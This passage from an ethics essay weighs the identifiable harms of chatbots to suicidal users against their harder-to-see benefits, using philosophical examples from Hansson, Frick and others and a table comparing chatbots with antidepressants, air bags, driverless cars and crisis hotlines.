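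The public knows Adam Raine's name and what ChatGPT wrote to him, but usually cannot identify anyone it saved. An example from Hansson helps show when this difference should matter. In it, three chemicals each cause cancer in five of every 1,000 people exposed to them. The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify each victim. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%. Researchers can detect this increase, but they cannot tell which cases the chemical caused. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, an increase too small to distinguish from random variation.

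The three chemicals do equal harm, so giving priority to the victims of the first just because we can name them would be a bias. Deaths linked to chatbots resemble those from the first chemical because each has a transcript and a grieving family. But many users die by suicide for other reasons, so whether a chatbot caused a death is often as uncertain as it is for the second or third chemical. The people a chatbot saves are nearly always as hard to identify as the victims of the third.

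Frick thinks there can be a good reason to favour an identified person. In his example, a miner called Jones will die unless we pay for an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other miners, reducing each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% and saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because Jones's claim to be saved from certain death is stronger than any other miner's claim to a two-point reduction in risk. If the money could instead protect 1,000 miners and save 20 lives on average, Frick accepts that we should let Jones die, although his theory cannot explain why. Rüger points out that the argument favours Jones because he is in greater danger, not because we know his name.

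A user who tells a chatbot that he is about to act is in a position like Jones's. The company knows which account he is using and may still be able to help him, so he has a stronger claim to an expensive human response than the average user has to a slightly safer model. Once a user has died, rescue is no longer possible, and the best reason to change the chatbot is that the transcript may reveal a danger to other users, even if nobody knows who they are.

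Protecting the most vulnerable can favour access to a chatbot, though people who want to protect them often assume it requires caution. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) discusses a conflict in public health between saving the greatest number of people and saving those most at risk. In the table above, adults are most at risk without the chatbot, at 211 deaths per 100,000. Releasing it to everyone reduces the highest risk in either group to 180, even though it harms teenagers, so a rule that considered only the worst-off group would favour access. The adults-only version does better still.

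The people in most danger are also easy to miss in averages for such large groups. A suicidal person with no therapist and no close friends may gain the most from a chatbot and be the least able to withstand a bad reply. Giving priority to the worst off is therefore not enough to choose between caution and access. It does mean companies and regulators should measure the effect on these users first, and that improving safeguards for them matters more than sparing other users a little inconvenience.

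### Which comparisons hold up

| Case | Consent | Who bears the harm | Can better design remove it? | How well researchers measure the benefit | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants | Patient or parent agrees, with a doctor's advice | Some patients, mainly those under 25 | No, but doctors can monitor patients | Well for symptoms, poorly for deaths | Drug makers |
| Air bags | Owners had little choice and children had none | Mostly children in the front seat | Almost entirely | Fairly well, from crash records | Car makers |
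| Driverless cars | Passengers choose to ride, other road users do not | Anyone on the road | Often, through software updates | Well for injuries, not yet for deaths | Operators |
| Crisis hotlines | Callers choose to call, but not whether police come | Callers | Partly, through training and policy | Poorly, with no trial of deaths | Nobody directly; governments provide much of the money |
| General-purpose chatbots | Users accept the terms, but some are children or in crisis | Mostly at-risk users | Probably for the worst replies, less so for dependence | Very poorly | The company |

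Early air bags are the closest moral comparison, because many of their victims were children who had not chosen the risk, and manufacturers could redesign the bags. The comparison is weaker for keeping children away from the danger, because a teenager can lose far more by giving up a chatbot than by moving to the back seat.

Antidepressants are a better guide to what researchers should measure because their effects on suicidal behaviour differ by age, which an average conceals. They also fit Frick's argument, since the same patient faces both the risk and the possible benefit, and a doctor can judge whether the benefit justifies the risk. Chatbot users seldom have anyone to make that judgment for them.

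The comparison with driverless cars holds for fixable defects and the duty to report them honestly, but not for benefits, because chatbots have no measure equivalent to crashes per mile. It is also misleading about consent, because a pedestrian hit by a Waymo never agreed to take part, whereas most people a chatbot might harm chose to use it, even if some were too young or too ill to understand the risk.

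Suicide hotlines serve the people most like a chatbot's at-risk users, and society accepts them without proof that they save lives. Chatbot companies can fairly ask for the same leniency about proof on deaths, since any service's effect on deaths is hard to measure. They have a weaker case for leniency on other outcomes, because a company with a billion users can run trials and correct mistakes far more easily than a hotline with volunteers and a tight budget.
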